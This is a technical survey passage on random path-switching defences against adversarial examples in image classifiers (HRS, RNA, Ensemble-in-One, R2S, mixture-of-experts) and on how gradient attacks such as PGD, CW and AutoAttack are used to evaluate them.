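Bottom-up training lowers the average loss over all paths but doesn't limit the loss of the worst one. In the 30 × 30 version, a single path with chance-level accuracy would lower the average accuracy by less than 0.08 points. If the other 894 paths matched the base model, six such paths would lower the average by less than the reported 0.48 points. Because paths share channels, one weak channel is more likely than a few isolated bad paths. One lower channel whose 30 paths all scored about 65% could cause the same 0.48-point drop if the other paths matched the base model.

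Wang and colleagues publish no accuracy figures for individual paths, including the worst. Their accuracy table has a column headed "Dev.(e-4)", which they do not define. It most likely gives the standard deviation of test accuracy over repeated tests of the same network, in ten-thousandths. The column has values for SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise, which have no separate channels to compare, but none for the base model, which gives the same result on every test. On CIFAR-10, the values for HRS are 26.81, 20.32 and 23.25 at 10, 20 and 30 channels per block, which would be 0.27, 0.20 and 0.23 percentage points. This agrees with the warning in Wang's code that accuracy varies slightly from run to run.

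On that reading, the column gives almost no information about the worst path. Suppose that each of the $n$ test images has its own draw, and that $p_i$ is the share of paths that classify image $i$ correctly. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is then

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

With 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and an average accuracy of 79%, σ cannot exceed 0.41 percentage points, however unequal the paths are. Every test mixes good and bad paths, so their differences largely cancel out. A network with some useless paths could have the same σ as one whose paths are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

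### Checking the paths one by one

The direct way to find weak paths is to turn off the random choice and test each path on the same images. For the 30 × 30 version, this gives a grid of 900 accuracy figures, with a row for each lower channel and a column for each upper one. A row of low figures points to a poor lower channel, and a column of low figures points to a poor upper channel. A single low figure means two otherwise sound channels do not work together.

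Testing all 900 paths takes much less work than 900 separate tests, because each lower channel has to process the test images only once. The tester can then pass the stored features to all 30 upper channels. With the layer sizes of the CIFAR-10 network, the upper channels add less than 4% to the arithmetic, so testing the full grid takes little more computation than testing 30 ordinary networks. Wang released two pre-trained HRS networks for CIFAR-10 in 2021, which would let others run this check without training anything.

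A useful report would give the average accuracy across the grid, the spread between paths and the accuracy of the worst path. The lowest of 900 measurements will be low partly by chance, so the tester should identify the worst path on one half of the test images and measure its accuracy on the other half. Before discarding the temporary upper channels from the block 1 runs, the trainer can record how accurate each lower channel was with its own upper channel, which gives a fair standard for comparison. If a lower channel scored 79% then and its row now averages 70%, the upper channels have not learned to use its output properly. If it scored 70% from the start, the trainer should replace that channel and retrain the block above it.

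## Training all paths together

Bottom-up training freezes each lower channel before the channels above it exist. The alternative is to train all paths in a single run. At each step, the trainer draws a random path, runs a batch of images through it and updates only the weights on that path. This joint path sampling lowers the average loss over all paths at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_{\theta,p}(x),\,y)\big]$$

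Here θ stands for all the stored weights and $p$ for the random path. The second training phase of Block Switching works this way with a single block. Joint sampling does the same across the whole network, so lower and upper channels adapt to each other.

### Where the savings come from

Training a randomly drawn path at each step saves little computation by itself. In the 30 × 30 version of HRS, each step would train one of the 30 channels in each block. Giving every channel 40 epochs of training would therefore take 1,200 epochs, or about 30 times the computation of training the base model, compared with about 40 times for bottom-up training.

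The large savings come from sharing more weights between paths. If every layer has two channels, each channel is on half of all paths and is used in half of all training steps, however many layers there are. A network with twenty such layers has 1,048,576 paths but only twice as many weights as the base model, and a single run of ordinary length can train all the paths.

Sharing weights between paths has two drawbacks. Two random paths through such a network use the same channel in half of their layers on average, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. In the 30 × 30 version of HRS, by contrast, most pairs of paths share no weights. A shared weight also has to work on many different paths, and a value that helps one path may harm another.

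### Switching only the normalisation layers

In 2022, Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, took sharing almost as far as it can go. Their method, RNA, gives all paths the same convolution filters and randomises only the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. Such a layer subtracts a mean μ from each value $y$, divides by a standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

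$$z = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Batch normalisation uses the same values of μ and σ, recorded during training, for every image. Instance normalisation computes them from each image, separately for each filter's output. The choice between them changes both the layer's output and the gradient an attacker would compute, even though the filters stay the same.

ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has 20 normalisation layers. RNA keeps both types of normalisation in each layer and picks one at random on every pass, which gives 2²⁰ paths. Going by the standard layer sizes, a second set of scales and shifts adds at most 9,600 numbers to about 11 million weights, which increases storage by less than 0.1%.

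Dong and colleagues chose the two types with the help of a bound on transfer. For two networks $a$ and $b$ and an ℓ2 budget ε, the transfer success rate $T$ satisfies

$$T \le \frac{R_a+R_b}{\ell_{\min} - G\,\varepsilon\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}+1\right) - \beta_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the networks' error rates on ordinary data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss for the attacker's target label, $G$ is the largest gradient norm, $\bar S$ is an upper limit on the similarity of the two gradients, and $\beta_{\max}$ measures how quickly the gradients can change. Less similar gradients, smaller gradients and a smoother loss all lower the bound. It gives no information when the subtracted terms exceed $\ell_{\min}$, so it is more useful as a guide to design than as a guarantee.

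The measurements are consistent with the guide. Layer normalisation and group normalisation both compute their statistics from the current image, and their gradients are similar. Networks using only one of them had 45.44% and 45.66% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and randomly switching between them gave 46.67%, about one point more than the better of the two. Batch and instance normalisation, which are less similar, scored 52.16% and 42.76% alone and 60.69% when switched, a gain of more than eight points over batch normalisation.

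### Training one path on another's adversarial examples

RNA combines joint path sampling with adversarial training. For each batch, the trainer

1. draws a path $p_a$ and makes adversarial examples on it with ten PGD steps of 2/255, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255;
2. draws a second path $p$ and runs the examples through it;
3. updates the weights to lower the loss on $p$.

Ordinary adversarial training would update the weights on $p_a$. Using a second path instead trains the network against transferred examples, which it will face if an attacker prepares an image on one path and the switchers then choose another. In a comparison using only group normalisation, this change raised clean accuracy from 75.50% to 77.54% and PGD accuracy from 49.57% to 51.32%. Dong and colleagues suggest that transferred examples are weaker, so training on them reduces clean accuracy less.

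The main CIFAR-10 results compare RNA with adversarially trained networks that use only batch normalisation. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch normalisation | 81.84% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| ResNet-18, RNA | 84.29% | 60.69% | 65.61% |
| WideResNet-32, batch normalisation | 85.27% | 55.06% | 52.24% |
| WideResNet-32, RNA | 86.46% | 63.34% | 67.88% |

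On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RNA raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 55.81% to 56.79% and its PGD accuracy from 28.71% to 35.55%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images, a ResNet-50 with RNA was 54.61% accurate against a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255.

The AutoAttack results may overstate RNA's robustness. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should be the harder test, as it is for the ordinary networks, but it reduced RNA's accuracy less than plain PGD did. This is probably because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has produced a wrong label. With a randomised network, one path can produce that label and the next may correct it. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, shows the same problem more clearly. It reduced the ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.35% accuracy but left RNA with 76.73%,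 because a change that only just fools one path is unlikely to fool another.

The PGD figure is therefore more credible, but it comes from an attack much like the one used in training. None of the attacks in the main results averages the gradient over several paths. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 59.94%, which shows that the attack had converged but not that a different attack would fail.

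### How much the shared filters cost

Dong and colleagues also measured how well adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks with different types of normalisation. A network with layer normalisation correctly classified 79.81% of clean images and 71.29% of adversarial examples made on a network with batch normalisation, a drop of about 8.5 percentage points.

Two random paths through RNA differ in about ten of their 20 normalisation layers. For pairs that differed in exactly ten, accuracy on transferred examples averaged 61.09%, 23 points below RNA's clean accuracy. The two experiments used somewhat different attacks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that shared filters make adversarial examples transfer much more easily. RNA's million paths need almost no extra memory, but they resemble each other far more than separate networks do.

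Making the paths more varied did not solve this, apparently because one set of filters can serve only a limited variety of paths. When each layer could choose independently among a wide range of group sizes, clean accuracy fell to 61.72% and PGD accuracy to 46.42%. Narrowing the range step by step improved both figures, and the two-type version was the best. A network that switched among batch, instance, group and layer normalisation, and trained each path on its own adversarial examples, failed to learn and had 10.45% clean accuracy.

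### Paths that learn from each other's weaknesses

*Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2021) gave each path more weights of its own. Its random gated network turns every convolutional layer into a switching block with two channels, which are parallel copies of the layer, and picks either channel with equal probability. ResNet-20, a small classifier with 19 convolutional layers on its main route, then has 2¹⁹ or 524,288 paths. Only one path is active at a time, so training needs about as much memory for intermediate results as training a single network.

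After a period of ordinary joint training, each step draws three paths and exposes a weakness in each one. The trainer takes two unrelated training images, $x_s$ and $x_t$, and picks a layer $l$ at random. For path $i$, PGD then looks for a slightly altered version of $x_s$ whose features at that layer resemble those of $x_t$:

$$x'_i = \underset{\|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_d}{\arg\min}\; \big\|f_i^{\,l}(z)-f_i^{\,l}(x_t)\big\|^2$$

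Suppose $x_s$ shows a ship and $x_t$ a cat. The resulting image still looks like the ship, but path $i$ computes a cat's features for it. The other two paths then train to label it "ship". Each of the three paths learns from examples made on the other two. Because the paths share weights, the trainer sums the gradients before making one update. The budget $\varepsilon_d$ is 0.07, more than twice the 8/255 usual in tests.

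This procedure comes from DVERGE, which trains several separate networks on one another's weaknesses. Each network learns from every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of networks. Ensemble-in-One samples three paths per training step, regardless of how many exist. In the version published in 2023, Cai and colleagues report that Ensemble-in-One took 10.9 hours to train with ResNet-20, compared with 13.5 hours for DVERGE with three networks and 49.3 hours with eight. Adversarial training of one network took 4.2 hours.

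They also measured the effects of sharing and mutual learning separately. Their attacker used substitute networks to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, with a perturbation budget of 0.031. An image counted as correctly classified only if none of the 30 versions caused a misclassification.

| Training method | Clean | Transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.2% | 0% |
| One network, trained on its own altered images | 84.7% | 69.8% |
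| Random gated network, each path trained on its own altered images | 87.3% | 70.3% |
| Random gated network, each path trained on the others' altered images | 88.3% | 75.4% |

Weight sharing recovered 2.6 points of clean accuracy and barely affected robustness. Cai and colleagues compare its effect to that of dropout, since random gating stops the network from overfitting the altered images. Mutual learning provided most of the remaining gain in robustness.

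### Why Ensemble-in-One keeps only one path

In all of those results, the network switches paths only during training. After training, Cai and colleagues pick one path at random, delete the rest of the network and fine-tune the chosen path on clean images, by default for five epochs. The deployed model has the size, speed and fixed predictions of an ordinary ResNet-20.

The 2021 version discusses deploying the whole network instead, with its gates still switching. Cai and colleagues expected this to help against white-box attacks, but accuracy then varied by one or two percentage points. A more serious difficulty is that adversarial examples transferred between paths far more often than between networks trained with DVERGE, though less often than between ordinary networks. They attribute this to the shared weights. Because of this transfer, combining several paths into an ensemble improved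 robustness less than they had hoped.

Adding a third copy of each layer lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 61.6% under transferred attacks with a budget of 0.03, and from 51.9% to 48.2% under white-box attacks with a budget of 0.01. Cai and colleagues suspect that the paths were undertrained, since each copy took part in only a third of the steps. The white-box attacks used about a third of the usual budget, so their results cannot be compared with those for RNA.

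A deployer does not need to search for a good path, because randomly chosen paths have similar robust accuracy. In the published version, the standard deviation across eight such paths was only 0.46 percentage points for ResNet-20 and 0.24 for VGG-16, an older and larger design. Together with the high transfer rates, this suggests that many of the paths make the same mistakes, although similar accuracy alone would not show that.

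### Switching among subnetworks of untrained weights

In both methods, shared weights have to adapt to many paths. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* reverses this relationship. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, start from a network with random weights and never train them. They search instead for a mask, a list of ones and zeros that decides which weights to keep. Each weight receives a score, the mask keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores, and training adjusts only the scores:

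$$\min_{m}\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(\hat m \odot \theta,\; x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big), \qquad \|\hat m\|_0 \le k$$

Here $m$ holds the scores, $\hat m$ is the resulting mask, θ is the fixed set of random weights and ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. The inner maximisation is the same as in adversarial training, but the search learns which connections to keep. Fu and colleagues call the resulting subnetworks robust scratch tickets. One that kept 20% of ResNet-18's weights came within 2.08 percentage points of the full, adversarially trained network's robust accuracy and within 2.43 points of its clean accuracy.

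Adversarial examples made on a ticket of one density transferred poorly to tickets of other densities. The defence, called R2S, therefore holds six tickets, which keep between 5% and 30% of the weights, and picks one at random for each prediction. Each ticket is stored as a mask of one bit per weight, about 3% of the space of a 32-bit weight. All paths draw on one pool of weights that belongs to none of them, which makes R2S the limiting case of weight sharing. The paths also don't conflict, because improving one mask cannot damage another. But every path needs its own search, so the number of paths cannot grow into the thousands, and an attacker who guesses the ticket will be right one time in six.

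Fu and colleagues tested R2S on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, including an EOT attack that averaged the gradients of all six tickets.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 81.73% | 50.19% | – | 46.39% |
| ResNet-18, R2S | 77.49% | 63.93% | 57.59% | 51.92% |
| WideResNet-32, adversarially trained | 85.93% | 52.27% | – | 49.66% |
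| WideResNet-32, R2S | 81.87% | 67.55% | 64.98% | 56.06% |

R2S lost about four points of clean accuracy in both networks, while RNA improved it. The gain in robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. For ResNet-18, it was 13.7 points under PGD but only 5.5 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack also reduced accuracy more than the EOT attack, which averages over the tickets, so the EOT attack had not found the worst perturbations within the budget. An attack that combined AutoAttack's methods with averaging would be a harder test than either.

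The result does not depend on untrained weights. When Fu and colleagues searched for tickets inside an adversarially trained network, switching among them gave 0.84 points more robust accuracy under PGD and 1.58 points more clean accuracy. The advantage of random weights is that one stored network can serve several tasks, each with its own masks.

### When the image chooses the route

Networks with several experts also send each input through only part of their weights, but they do not choose that part at random. In a mixture of experts, a small learned network called the router assigns a weight $a_i(x)$ to each expert $f_i$, and the output is

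$$F(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,f_i(x), \qquad \sum_i a_i(x) = 1$$

A sparse version uses only the one or two experts with the largest weights. This learned routing lets experts specialise, but the same image always takes the same route. A white-box attacker can therefore work out which experts will process an image, and can also alter the image to change the route. Random switching prevents both, because the draw does not depend on the image.

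In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy can fall when adversarial training ignores the possibility of a changed route. They trained four ResNet-18 experts on CIFAR-10 with a router that picks one for each image. Between epochs 80 and 90, clean accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points and robust accuracy by more than 10. They attribute the drop to the router, which had begun sending attacked images to a different expert. Training had protected the experts the router was already using and left others weak.

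Their remedy, RT-ER, adds a term for the expert with the second-largest routing weight, $f_2$:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\, f_2(x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on an attacked image. The second measures how far the attack moves the probabilities predicted by the expert on the next most likely route, and β sets its weight. If a perturbation pushes the image onto that route, the expert there has already been trained to resist it. With β at 6, clean accuracy was 77.81%, slightly below the 79.08% of ordinary adversarial training, but accuracy under 50 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 rose from 53.74% to 69.09%. With β at 9, the second term outweighed the first so heavily that accuracy fell to chance.

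Those PGD figures are too optimistic. Under AutoAttack, RT-ER's accuracy was 54.36%, about 15 points lower. Gradients cannot pass through the hard selection of one expert, which can weaken PGD. On an undefended mixture, a PGD attack on the whole model left 52.54% accuracy, but an attack aimed only at the experts left 3.11%. A white-box attacker can use the second attack. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the PGD test on RT-ER with a smooth average of the experts in place of the hard choice, accuracy barely changed, at 68.96%. AutoAttack still found many adversarial examples that this test had missed. Even so, RT-ER did better under AutoAttack than AdvMoE, an earlier defence for mixtures of experts, which kept 44.17% accuracy.

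The same group derives a radius within which the prediction cannot change. The radius shrinks as the experts or the router become more sensitive to the input, which supports strengthening every expert. However, the derivation assumes that routing weights change gradually. A router that picks a single expert can switch experts after a tiny change to the image, so the guarantee does not cover the hard routing used in the experiments.

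To recover clean accuracy, Zhang and colleagues combine the outputs of a standard mixture and a robust one, with 70% of the weight on the robust one, and train the two together. This raised clean accuracy to 92.29%, with 54.55% under AutoAttack. But running AutoAttack on the standard mixture alone and transferring the examples to the combined model was more effective, reducing accuracy to 45.55%.

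### Experts that receive too little training

Learned routing can also leave some experts with too little training data. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced layers or blocks in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with sparse expert layers and trained the networks on CIFAR-100. The expert layers improved robustness when combined with adversarial training but made little difference without it. The best results came from a single expert layer deep in the network.

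A router tends to send more images to whichever experts do well early in training, which improves those experts further. Designers add a balancing term to the loss to prevent this. Pavlitska and colleagues found that with the switch loss, a common choice, the router still sent most images to a few experts. These had received most of the adversarial training, and some were more robust alone than the full network, whose router sent attacked images to experts less able to classify them. In models with 4 and 16 experts, the more robust experts reached about 25% accuracy under PGD, and the best exceeded the ordinary ResNet-18 by up to 7.5 percentage points.

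A random switcher with equal probabilities cannot develop this bias, since every channel gets the same share of the training images. But the shares can still become too small. In the expert networks, robustness improved up to about eight experts and then declined, which Pavlitska and colleagues attribute to the small number of inputs each expert received. Ensemble-in-One had a similar problem with three copies per layer. Bottom-up training avoids this problem by giving each channel a full training run.

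In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) use all nine of their ResNet-18 experts for every image instead of making a hard selection. They first train one expert on clean images, four on FGSM examples and four on PGD examples, then train all nine together with a gate that weights their outputs. The training attacks are randomised, with an FGSM budget between 0.01 and 0.09 and a varying number of PGD steps, so that the experts do not adapt to one attack strength. Nothing is random at test time, so an attacker would learn nothing new by averaging over repeated runs, and an ordinary gradient attack can pass through the gate and all nine experts. Meymani and Razavi-Far report clean accuracy above 90% and better robustness than earlier expert-based defences under FGSM and PGD, but each prediction takes roughly nine times the computation of a single ResNet-18.

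### How the training methods compare

We can't tell from the published figures whether joint or bottom-up training produces a better switching network. Wang and colleagues trained HRS without adversarial examples on a small classifier, while RNA combined switching with adversarial training on a much larger one. A direct test would be to train the same two-block network both ways, with the same number of epochs per channel, and compare the accuracy of the paths and how well adversarial examples transfer between them.

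| Method | Training runs | Weights shared between paths | Adversarial training | What is deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up training (HRS) | One per channel, 60 for the 30 × 30 version | None for most pairs of paths | No | All paths, with a random choice for each pass |
| RNA | One | All convolution filters | Yes, on examples made on another path | All paths, with a random choice for each pass |
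| Ensemble-in-One | One, plus brief fine-tuning | About half the layers | Related method, using altered images made on other paths | One fixed path |
| R2S | One mask search per subnetwork, six in all | One pool of untrained weights | Yes, to find the masks | Six subnetworks, with a random choice for each prediction |
| RT-ER | One | Router only | Yes, with extra protection for the second-ranked expert | All experts, with a learned choice of one or two |
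| Sparse expert layers | One | Everything outside the expert layers | Yes, in the most robust versions | All experts, with a learned choice of one or more |
| Divided We Fall | Nine for the experts, then one joint run | Gate only | Yes, with random attack strengths | All nine experts, weighted by a learned gate |

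## Why switching disturbs a gradient attack, and what it costs

RNA and R2S combine switching with adversarial training, so it is hard to tell how much of their robustness comes from switching. Block Switching and HRS train on clean images only, so any robustness they have must come from the random choice of path.

### Two effects of a random choice

In the Block Switching paper, Wang and colleagues separate two ways in which a random network hinders an attacker. One is that the attacker crafts the adversarial example on the paths active during the attack, but the defender classifies it on newly drawn paths. With five channels in one block, the new channel differs from the one used in the last attack step 80% of the time, and the example then fails unless it also works on the new channel.

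Switching also disturbs the search for the adversarial example, because each gradient is a single draw from a distribution and may point away from the direction that would work best on average. Suppose raising one pixel's value increases the loss on three of the five channels and lowers it on the other two. PGD then moves the pixel up in 60% of its steps and down in 40%, so each step moves it up by only a fifth of the step size on average. FGSM, which takes one step, moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time.

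An attacker can overcome much of this second effect with more computation. In the example, the pixel still drifts upwards, and taking many small steps or averaging over several draws will bring it near the upper limit of the budget. More computation helps less against the change of path, because there may be no single image within the budget that fools every path.

Wang and colleagues point out that the random gradients that slow the attack down also make the resulting image more likely to work on other paths. The attacker wants an image that succeeds on average over random draws of the path, and gradients from many paths steer the search towards such an image.

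### How widely the gradients spread

Wang and colleagues argue that a good randomisation scheme should spread the gradients widely, because following a gradient would be no better than a random walk if every direction were equally likely. They compared SAP with Block Switching by running the CW attack on both and sampling the gradient 100 times at each of several input dimensions (single pixel values). The SAP gradients formed one narrow peak, while the Block Switching gradients formed several peaks over a wider range. In the HRS paper, dropout and Gaussian noise also gave one peak, and HRS gave several.

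SAP, dropout and noise perturb a single network, so their gradients scatter around that network's gradient, while the channels of a switching block are trained separately and their gradients have no common centre. A five-channel network has only five possible gradients for a given image, and they can be far apart.

The HRS paper also compares the standard deviation of the gradients with the defence rate, the share of attacks that fail. The base model's gradients don't vary, and its defence rate was 29.18%. Gaussian noise raised the rate to 39.92%, and the 30 × 30 version of HRS raised it to 69.70%. The attack in this comparison was probably weaker than the paper's strongest, since PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded every time against Gaussian noise.

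Standard deviation is an imperfect measure of how much switching disturbs a gradient attack. If every gradient doubled in length, the standard deviation would double too, but FGSM and PGD under an ℓ∞ budget would not change, because they use only the sign of each gradient entry. A better measure would compare only the gradients' directions.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2021), in *GradDiv*, use such a measure. They scale each gradient to length one, average the resulting vectors over the random draws, and take the length of the average, which they call the mean resultant length, ρ. If all gradients point the same way, ρ is 1. If they cancel out completely, ρ is 0. Lee and colleagues then show that ρ limits what one small step can achieve. For a step of ℓ2 length α in any direction $u$,

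$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[L(f_\omega(x+\alpha u),y)-L(f_\omega(x),y)\big] \;\le\; \alpha\,M\,\rho + O(\alpha^2)$$

where $M$ is the largest length any of the gradients can have. The proof takes two steps. To first order, the expected rise in loss is α times the inner product of $u$ and the average gradient, which is largest when $u$ points along that average. The average gradient can't be longer than $M\rho$. The argument also shows why EOT is the natural attack, since the average gradient is locally the best direction to follow.

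For a switching network, ρ depends on the number of paths and on how well their gradients agree. If $N$ equally likely paths have gradients with an average pairwise cosine of $c$, then

$$\rho = \sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{N}}$$

If the paths' gradients are at right angles ($c=0$), five paths give a ρ of 0.45, so an attacker who averages over them still achieves up to 45% of the loss increase possible against one fixed path. With $c=0.2$, five paths give 0.60, 30 paths give 0.48, and no number of paths brings ρ below 0.45. Adding paths helps a lot at first, but after that, making much difference requires less similar paths.

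Lee and colleagues tested the idea by adding a penalty for aligned gradients to the training of Adv-BNN, an adversarially trained network that draws its weights at random from learned distributions. For one MNIST image, the penalty lowered ρ from 0.64 to 0.15 and cut the loss increase under an EOT attack by about 75%. It also raised average accuracy from 24% to 75% when examples crafted on one sampled network were transferred to others.

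On CIFAR-10, the penalty for spreading the gradients helped much more against an attacker who ignored the network's randomness. With a budget of 8/255, it raised accuracy from 66.32% to 75.72% when PGD used one fixed draw of the network throughout, but only from 43.39% to 45.88% when PGD averaged ten draws per step.

A wide spread of gradients can also make a network look more robust than it is. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) trained networks to have diverse gradients and found that their MNIST network was less accurate under black-box attacks than under white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed. They acknowledge that their method may be obscuring gradients as well as improving robustness, and adding adversarial examples to the training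 set closed the gap. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) give a starker example in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. A defence that transforms each image at random kept 70.79% accuracy against ordinary EOT but only 6.34% against a better attack, whose success they explain by the variance of its gradients.

### A condition for surviving an attack

*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) analyses when a prediction survives an attack computed on different random draws. In this analysis, the network can average several draws for each prediction, and a switching network that uses one path per image is the single-draw case.

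Suppose the drawn network gives the correct class $y$ a score of $f_y(x)$ and a wrong class $c$ a score of $f_c(x)$. Three quantities determine whether a perturbation δ changes the label to $c$:

- the margin $m_c = f_y(x)-f_c(x)$, which is how far the correct class is ahead;
- the length $g_c$ of the margin's gradient, which is how quickly the margin can shrink as the image changes;
- the angle $\alpha_c$ between δ and the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest.

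If the scores are linear in the image, the prediction stays correct exactly when

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m_c}{g_c\,\cos\alpha_c}$$

for every wrong class $c$ with a positive cosine. The right-hand side is the distance to the decision boundary in the direction of the attack. With a margin of 2 and a gradient length of 4, the boundary is 0.5 away along the steepest route. If the attack direction is off by 60 degrees, the distance doubles to 1.0. At 90 degrees or more, the perturbation never reaches that boundary, however long it is.

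Real networks are not linear. For networks whose gradients change at a limited rate $L$, Däubener and Fischer prove that the following condition is sufficient:

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m_c}{g_c\,\cos\alpha_c + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\delta\|_2}$$

The extra term accounts for the worst curvature the network could have. If a prediction passes this test for every wrong class, that particular perturbation cannot change it, though a prediction that fails may also remain unchanged. The test does not cover other perturbations of the same size, so its guarantee is much weaker than that of randomised smoothing.

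The margin and the gradient length matter for ordinary networks too. Randomness enters through the angle. When the attacker and the defender use the same fixed network, the attacker can bring the angle close to zero. When they use different draws, their gradients differ, so the attack direction is off. Däubener and Fischer model the gradients as random vectors with mean μ and some variance. They give no exact formula for the expected angle, but in simulations with 1,000 dimensions the angle grew with the variance and shrank as the mean vector became longer.

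A standard approximation for many dimensions shows how this works. Let $V$ be the variance of the gradient added up over all dimensions. If the attacker averages $S$ draws and the defender uses one, then

$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\big(\|\mu\|^2+V\big)\big(\|\mu\|^2+V/S\big)}}$$

Suppose $V$ is three times $\|\mu\|^2$. An attacker who uses one draw is off by about 76 degrees. Averaging ten draws reduces this to 64 degrees, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it to 60. Each extra draw removes less of the variance on the attacker's side than the one before, and the angle stays above zero because the defender's own draw is still random.

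Increasing the defender's number of draws has a different effect. Averaging more draws per prediction brings the defender's gradient closer to the mean, which reduces the angle and makes the attack direction more accurate, but it also shortens the gradient because the random parts cancel out. The product $g_c\cos\alpha_c$ is the slope of the margin along the attack direction, and its expected value is the same for any number of draws. In a CIFAR-10 test using dropout, accuracy under attack was 47.18% with one draw per prediction and 47.02% with 100, while clean accuracy rose from 92.68% to 93.69%. If this holds for switching networks, a defender could average several paths to gain a little clean accuracy without making the network easier to attack, but each image would need several passes.

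The experiments support the direction of the theory more than its exact numbers. Of two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in dropout rate, the one with more dropout had more variable predictions and was 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate under attack. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the linear condition predicted accuracy well when perturbations were small. The condition that allows for curvature was too strict to be of much practical use. As perturbations grew, the share of images that met it approached zero, even though the network still classified many images correctly.

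### Block Switching against the CW attack

The networks that Däubener and Fischer studied have so many possible random draws that the attacker and the defender almost never use the same one. A five-channel Block Switching network has only five paths, so the defender often draws the same path as the attacker. This difference matters for interpreting the original Block Switching results.

Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ordinary network, the same network with SAP, and a network with a five-channel switching block. The CW attack ran for 100 iterations, with ten rounds of search to set the constant that balances the size of the input change against the attack's success.

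| Attack | Ordinary network | SAP | Block Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 34.0% | 32.8% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, CW | 100.0% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 100.0% | 93.3% | 22.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the CW attack also needed larger changes against Block Switching, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.69 compared with 0.54 against the ordinary network. With nine channels, the attack's success rate fell to 12.1%.

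These figures are close to the rates expected if each adversarial example fooled only one channel. Such an example would succeed when the switcher picked the same channel again, which happens 20% of the time with five channels and 11.1% with nine. The measured rates were 21.0% and 22.2% with five channels and 12.1% with nine. A success rate of one in $N$ would also drop steeply at first and then level off, as the measured rate did.

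The CW attack is likely to produce examples that barely cross the decision boundary because, like the DeepFool attack on RNA, it looks for the smallest change that works. An attacker could push the examples further past the boundary by setting κ higher, but the paper doesn't list the value of κ it used. The low success rates therefore show only that barely successful examples don't carry over from one channel to another. Examples with larger changes could still fool several channels at once.

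### HRS against PGD

The HRS paper tested such examples. PGD and CW-PGD can use the whole perturbation budget instead of looking for the smallest change. With a budget of 8/255, the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, two and a half times the average length of the CW examples against Block Switching. PGD succeeded in 51.1% of cases against HRS and CW-PGD in 54.5%, while both succeeded every time against SAP, dropout and Gaussian noise at the settings tested in the same comparison.

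HRS was clearly the strongest of these defences, but adversarial examples still often carried over between paths. The smallest of the main HRS versions has 100 paths, so the path that classified the image was the last one attacked at most about one time in 100, yet about half of the attacks succeeded. Each PGD step used whichever path was active at the time, so 100 steps would sample many paths, and the finished perturbation combined their gradients.

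A separate experiment varied the number of blocks, with five channels in each, and measured CW-PGD's success rate at 8/255.

| Network | CW-PGD success rate |
|---|---|
| One block of 5 | 85.5% |
| Two blocks of 5 | 81.2% |
| Three blocks of 5 | 65.9% |

The attack succeeded 85.5% of the time against the one-block version, which amounts to five separate networks with no shared weights. Block Switching's CW results would suggest a rate of only 20% for five channels. Separate training therefore did not prevent the attack from transferring between networks at this budget.

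Adding a second block raised the number of paths from 5 to 25 but lowered the attack's success rate by only 4.3 points, probably because the 25 paths still share five feature extractors. A third block lowered the success rate by another 15.3 points, but clean accuracy fell by nearly four points. In the main experiments, two blocks with more channels limited CW-PGD to a 54.5% success rate. More channels thus gave more protection than a third block and reduced clean accuracy far less.

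All these results date from 2019 and come from small networks with about 79% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They measure the standard white-box attack, in which the attacker takes one gradient per step while the network keeps switching. The attack settings also have flaws. For example, the default step size in Wang's code is 0.1, more than three times the whole perturbation budget.

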